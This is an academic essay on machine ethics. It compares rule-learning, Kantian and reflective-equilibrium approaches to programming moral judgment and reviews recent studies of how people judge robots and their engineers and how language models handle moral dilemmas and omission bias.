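Anderson and Anderson, who did much of the early work in machine ethics, built systems for health care that learn how to balance Ross's prima facie duties. Hooker and Kim (2018) describe and then criticize this procedure in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. In one example, a doctor has prescribed a drug that will make a patient slightly more comfortable if taken at a certain time. The system reminds the patient, but he doesn't want to take it then, so the system must decide whether to notify the person overseeing his care.

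The Andersons assume that three duties are relevant, and score how far each option satisfies or violates them:

| | Not harming | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The correct answer, "Don't notify", comes from the work of biomedical ethicists, as do the answers for other versions of the case with different scores. A program searched for a general rule that gives the ethicists' answer every time. The rule it found is that a health care worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or a serious loss of benefit.

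The Andersons use Ross's method but have a computer do the generalizing. They go further than Ross would have, because they use verdicts about particular cases to find a general rule for how much a duty weighs, at least for one kind of decision, and Ross denied that there is any such rule. They rely on ethicists because they believe that long, deep thought about ethics makes someone a better judge than ordinary people.

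Hooker and Kim object that moral intuitions respond to irrelevant features of a situation, and that ethicists' intuitions seem no more reliable than anyone else's. The review they cite for the second claim is mostly about how ethicists behave, as they admit, but later experiments on order effects support them. Hooker and Kim also argue that the system can't learn anything where ethicists disagree. The Andersons would not let a machine choose in such cases, but Hooker and Kim reply that it may have to, since doing nothing is also a choice.

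They also object to the scores. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to prevent this, whereas −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. It is strange for the manager's autonomy to become more valuable as more people stand to gain from violating it. But the objection assumes that the machine adds up the scores, whereas under the rule it learned for patients, it doesn't challenge a fully autonomous decision, however large the benefit.

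Delphi, a system from 2021, learned from the public instead. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report in *Incoherent by Design?* that its developers trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced ethical judgments. Today's language models learn from far more moral opinion, though nobody collected it for that purpose. Zhu and Lazar (2026) observe in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that training on internet text, followed by instruction and human feedback, was enough for at least a certain kind of moral reasoning. Nobody can say whose judgments a language model learned from, or which duties those judgments concerned, as precisely as the Andersons could for their system.

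### Rules without intuitions

Hooker and Kim want to derive a machine's rules from the requirement that reasons be consistent. They hold that every action rests on reasons, so it has the form "If these conditions hold, do this." Reasons that justify my action must justify the same action for anyone else they apply to. I must therefore be able to rationally believe that my reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted as I do.

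In their example, a shopper steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would lock up its watches and hire guards, and he could no longer get away with it, so his reasons fail the test. A person also can't pass the test by describing his reasons too narrowly. An ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss might point out that few drivers are ever in that position. But if he would do the same when late to pick up his children, his real reason is that he wants to be on time, and if every driver used the siren for that reason, the city would soon stop them.

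This test works rather well for the motel voyeur. If everyone who wanted to watch guests and expected to get away with it did so, guests would start searching their rooms, and voyeurs could no longer expect to get away with it. His act therefore fails the test even if the guest is not harmed, and reaching that verdict doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about the case.

The desert island promise is a harder case. If survivors always broke such promises when a hospital could do more good with the money, dying people would stop relying on those promises. But this survivor's friend is already dead and the money is available, so his reasons for choosing the hospital might still hold. Whether he passes the test seems to depend on whether his reasons include having won his friend's trust.

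Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, continues this approach with a logic of Kant's principle that we should act only on maxims we could will as universal laws. A maxim here consists of an action and a purpose, such as "I will make a false promise to repay Jan in order to get money to travel." The procedure has three steps:

1. Suppose that the agent wills a world in which everyone with that purpose acts in that way.
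2. Suppose that she also wills to act on her maxim in that world.
3. Check whether these two suppositions lead to a contradiction.

In a world where everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, nobody believes promises, so a false promise doesn't get you money. The agent relies on her promise to work in a world where it can't, and this contradiction makes the maxim impermissible. Olson also proves that it is impermissible to murder a rival for a job, because in the imagined world somebody would murder you for the job too. The third proof is about never helping anyone so that you have more leisure. People can't survive without some help, so an agent who wills that nobody helps anyone wills a world in which she isn't alive to enjoy her leisure.

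Because the logic takes purposes into account, it can distinguish a surgeon from someone who cuts a person to kill her. A rule such as "Do no harm" would need a special exception for surgery. But the proofs depend on the facts the programmer supplies. The proof about promises assumes that people believe promises only if nobody ever makes a false one. In reality, people make false promises every day and others still believe many of them. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and that the logic would need words like "few" and "most" to express this.

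Olson also concedes that the logic may not remove moral intuition entirely, because someone still has to describe the act. Killing a rival can also be described as "destroying a collection of cells", and under that description the maxim might pass. Choosing the proper description probably takes moral judgment.

We also use intuitions to decide whether to trust the procedure. Olson calls the false promise "intuitively impermissible" before proving that it is, and Hooker and Kim criticize the Andersons' scores by describing an innocent manager in prison. If the logic had permitted murdering the rival, surely nobody would have programmed it into a machine. Designers use verdicts to check the output of these systems, even though the systems don't take verdicts as input.

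In their later work with Donaldson, Hooker and Kim use observation only to test factual claims. An ethical principle determines which claim the machine must test, for instance whether shops would tighten security if everybody stole when they could. The machine then uses data to find out whether the claim is true. These data can include surveys of what people value, but the surveys can't supply the principle.

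### Which theory, and who may revise it?

A designer who trusts principles might prefer to program utilitarianism directly. But Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, argue that consequentialism leaves too many choices open, which they call "free variables". Intuitions about how to set these variables conflict. Suppose one policy leads to 10 people with 8 units of well-being each, and another to 20 people with 5 each. The second has the greater total, 100 against 80, but the lower average. The rule "maximize well-being" doesn't determine which policy to choose, and neither does the rule that everyone counts equally. The designer must also decide what well-being is and whether to judge acts by their actual or expected results.

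Shulman and colleagues also compare a machine built to implement a theory with a person who professes the same theory. The two might behave differently. Smart, for example, admitted that he would almost certainly keep the promise his theory told him to break, whereas a machine that simply maximized the good would break it. Utilitarians may have lived fairly safely with their theory partly because their habits didn't follow it. Shulman and colleagues conclude that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology to succeed fully.

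*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that deontological morality is "no royal road to safe AI" and may bring distinctive risks. For instance, a machine that could never break a promise might finish a promised job instead of preventing a disaster nearby. Ross's theory avoids this by giving every promise a limited weight, but someone still has to decide how much weight each promise gets.

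Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, suggests that developers should use the wide reflective equilibrium that Rawls and Daniels favored. Brophy thinks developers already do something similar when they start with a large body of human judgments in the training data, filter out some of the worst, and apply general principles to the rest. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution.

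In Brophy's account from May 2025, the important difference from reflective equilibrium is that the principles could change the model's answers but couldn't be revised in light of them. The model could only interpret the principles with some flexibility, as the US Supreme Court interprets the Constitution without amending it. In a reflective equilibrium, an answer that seemed clearly wrong after careful thought might show that a principle was badly drafted, and the developers would then revise both the principle and the model.

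That seems a sensible way to treat principles that nobody claims are self-evident. But a team of utilitarians and a team of Ross's followers could both use the method conscientiously and still build different machines. Brophy replies that we can compare rival equilibria as we compare scientific theories, by how much they explain and how well they fit the facts. Ross and Moore, however, disagreed about which convictions a theory has to explain, so this comparison may only lead to the same disagreement.

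Developers must also choose whose verdicts to use. Many train models on the preferences of people paid to compare pairs of answers. A worker may prefer an answer because it seems more ethical, or just because it is more agreeable. Such rankings are much closer to evidence of what people will accept than to considered judgments.

### The robot and its programmers

Nearly all the verdicts in the debate between Ross and his critics concern human agents. A designer who applies them to a machine assumes that people would judge the machine, or the act of programming it, the same way. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this assumption on 1,002 American adults in August 2025.

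A mine train with four miners aboard has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. Switching it to a side rail will save the four but kill a miner standing there. Each participant read one of four versions of this scenario and said whether switching was permissible and whether it should happen.

| What participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman switching the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
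| A repair robot switching it | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot "programmed by the company's engineers" switching it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers programming the robot to switch it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Approval of the repairman and the robot did not differ reliably, but approval fell when the story mentioned the engineers. The programmed robot got about 9 points less approval than the plain robot on the first question and 10 points less on the second, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The engineers' approval was about 8 points below the repairman's on both questions, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in twenty. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that people hold designers to a stricter standard than human agents.

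Part of the effect may come from the wording. Any repair robot must have been programmed by someone, so the second and third versions describe almost the same facts, like the two descriptions in the disease problem. We can't tell from the percentages whether the extra words distorted people's judgment or drew attention to something relevant that readers of the plain version had overlooked.

The engineers' case involves a different act, however, and both consequentialists and Ross could judge it differently. The repairman makes one decision about one train, but the engineers adopt a policy. Suppose the robot sometimes mistakes a harmless situation for an emergency. Each correct switch saves a net three lives, and each mistaken one kills a person without saving anyone. The policy does more harm than good if the robot makes more than three such mistakes for every real emergency. Participants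 may have had something like this in mind, although the story didn't mention mistakes.

Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or may object to giving such decisions to a machine at all. In explaining their answers, 8% of participants who read about the plain robot and 12% of those who read about the programmed robot mainly said that robots lack moral agency. These figures are tentative because a language model sorted the explanations.

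Chen and Xie conclude that designers could aim for the norms for a human in the same situation, the norms for a machine, or the norms for someone who programs a machine. Hooker and Kim had already chosen the last. They treat the programmer as the agent and ask what rules a human may ethically put into a machine.

Other research that Chen and Xie review shows that people sometimes want machines to be more utilitarian than humans and sometimes less. When saving several people requires using a victim as a means, more people think a robot should do it than think a human should. When resources are scarce, people are more likely to want an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit. A designer therefore can't simply adjust all the human verdicts in a utilitarian direction.

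The choice of question matters too. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that switching was impermissible but should happen anyway. Some of them may have meant that switching was necessary but would still wrong the miner. A machine trained on their answers about permissibility would learn the opposite of what it would learn from their answers about what should happen. The story also didn't say whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data. Language models are trained on data, and people may hold engineers less responsible for behavior that nobody explicitly programmed.

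### The same outcomes with the defaults reversed

Researchers have also started giving matched cases to the models themselves. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a benchmark of 218 pairs to test for omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is lying in the road in pain. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if you tell him to, and you must decide whether to tell him. In the second, he is about to kill it, and you must decide whether to stop him.

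The possible outcomes are the same in both versions, but doing nothing leads to opposite ones. A model that cares only about the deer should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. They tested eight models in their main study and five more in a supplement. These are some of the results:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred |
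|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

In all three model families compared, larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones. Most of the models tested are small or old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

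It is also debatable whether answering "no" twice is a bias. Suppose the quick death is better than the slow one by *v* units, and acting needs an extra justification worth *w* units. You should then give the order if *v* is greater than *w*, and stop your friend if −*v* is greater than *w*. If *v* is 30 and *w* is 50, answering "no" both times is consistent. For a simple utilitarian, *w* is zero, so two "no"s make sense only when the outcomes are equally good. But a view like Quinn's, on which harming is harder to justify than failing to help, could produce some of these answers. Answering "yes" twice is harder to defend because it requires *w* to be negative, as if interfering were good in itself.

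If something like *w* influences the models' answers, they should answer "no" to both most often when the outcomes are nearly balanced. The data fit this. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each case from five philosophical perspectives, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and kept the cases where at least two perspectives consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models answered "no" to both in 30% of these cases on average, compared with about 12% of the cases left out. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertainty makes models settle on inaction too early, which would also fit the data.

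A slight preference for the word "no" is a simpler possible explanation than a moral preference for inaction. Both would produce the same score, because leaving things alone means answering "no" in every pair. Rewriting half the questions so that "yes" meant leaving things alone would help to separate the two.

The team also tried four ways of reducing the bias. Asking the eight models to think step by step cut the average rate of double "no"s from 30% to 14%, but double "yes"es rose from 6% to 14%. Asking them to state a moral principle before answering cut the rate of double "no"s to 21%. Asking them to argue against their initial answer raised the double "no" rate to 40%, and asking them to imagine the reversed case raised it to 57%.

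Stating a principle made the double "no"s less common in six of the models, an improvement Singer might welcome, but in Llama 3.1 8B they rose from 49% to 90%. If the difference between doing and allowing matters, some of the answers that became consistent about outcomes may have become worse.

### Do models apply principles consistently?

A model's stated reasons may also change with the balance of outcomes. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) analyzed models' reasoning in more than 600 trolley problems. Advanced models gave more deontological reasons in balanced scenarios and more consequentialist ones in imbalanced scenarios. If "balanced" means that similar numbers of lives are at stake on each side, we would expect this pattern from a follower of Ross, who thought duties could decide a case when the good on each side is about equal. But a consequentialist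 might give the same reasons when counting lives produces a tie. To distinguish them, we would have to do what Ross did and keep raising the good on one side until the model changes its verdict.

Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions within a single moral outlook. They gave three models four scenarios, each with three differently worded questions for each outlook. In one scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and you tell her that he is at the grocery store. The researchers translated the answers into logical statements and compared them two at a time. The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That maximum comes from the duty questions in the dementia scenario, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all four scenarios, about a quarter of the pairs conflicted for questions about duty and about a fifth for questions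 about consequences.

Even these lower figures may be too high, because the questions weren't always about the same thing. One was whether it is morally correct to lie to the woman, given the duty to tell the truth. Another was whether it is correct to tell her the truth, given the duty to protect her. In one of the published contradictions, a model's first answer was that the choice depends on motives and consequences, and its second was that it depends on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm. Most people would see these as vague versions of the same point.

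Sensitivity to irrelevant details is a clearer problem. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. If a model's verdict on a promise changes because the story mentions something sad and unrelated, the verdict fails Rawls's standard for a considered judgment, just as an easily influenced person's would.

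Zhu and Lazar themselves are more optimistic. They reexamined a benchmark in which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Three leading models covered only about 70% of these points when they discussed the dilemmas. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists instead, they covered between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points. The philosophers also missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of theirs.

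Four much smaller models did nearly as well at writing lists, capturing 81% to 86% of the points, but they covered under 60% in open discussion. So listing considerations seems to be easy even for a weak language model. In Ross's terms, the models are good at identifying prima facie duties. Judging which duty is weightiest in a particular case is harder, and Ross thought that people too have only probable opinions about that.

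In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) studied the internal activity of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi asked the models either whether an act was acceptable given a certain rule or whether it was acceptable given its effects. One pattern of activity tracked which kind of question the model was given, and a separate pattern tracked whether the act was acceptable. Artificially strengthening the first pattern changed the models' judgments.

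Shi explicitly rejects reading this as evidence that the models contain separate deontological and utilitarian parts. To separate the two kinds of question, a model only has to distinguish two ways of asking, and it needn't have adopted a moral theory. On newly worded questions, a detector built from the internal activity identified the kind of question 59% of the time, while a simple keyword search did so 75% of the time. The pattern also didn't predict which kind of reasoning a model used when the question was neutral.

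### What agreement with people shows

Suppose a model judges, as most people probably would, that the survivor on the desert island should keep his promise. This adds very little to the case for keeping it, because the model's judgment isn't independent of theirs. The model learned from text written by people who mostly think promises matter, so it would probably give the same answer whether or not they are right.

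Agreement between several models is also weak evidence, because they learned from much of the same text. Their answers to famous cases are even weaker evidence, since a model trained on the internet was probably trained on many discussions of the trolley problem and may be repeating the usual answer.

The model's answer is more useful as a forecast of what people will accept. A designer could use it as a cheap substitute for a survey if someone had checked its forecasts against real respondents. Even then, the people who write about ethics online aren't a fair sample of the people who will live with the machine. And a model that predicts what people think of a repairman may not predict what they think of engineers who program a robot to do the same thing.

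Testing a model on new matched pairs can show more than its agreement with human verdicts on old ones. If the model changes its verdict when the owner of the house consents to the stranger's nap, but not when the stranger's name or the order of the sentences changes, it has probably learned which features people treat as morally relevant. A machine needs that ability to deal with unfamiliar situations. But this result doesn't show that people are right about which features matter.

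A model could give us better evidence about what is right by pointing out a consideration we had overlooked. The lists in Zhu and Lazar's study suggest that models can sometimes do this. We could then examine the consideration ourselves, and it wouldn't matter that the suggestion came from a machine trained on human opinions.
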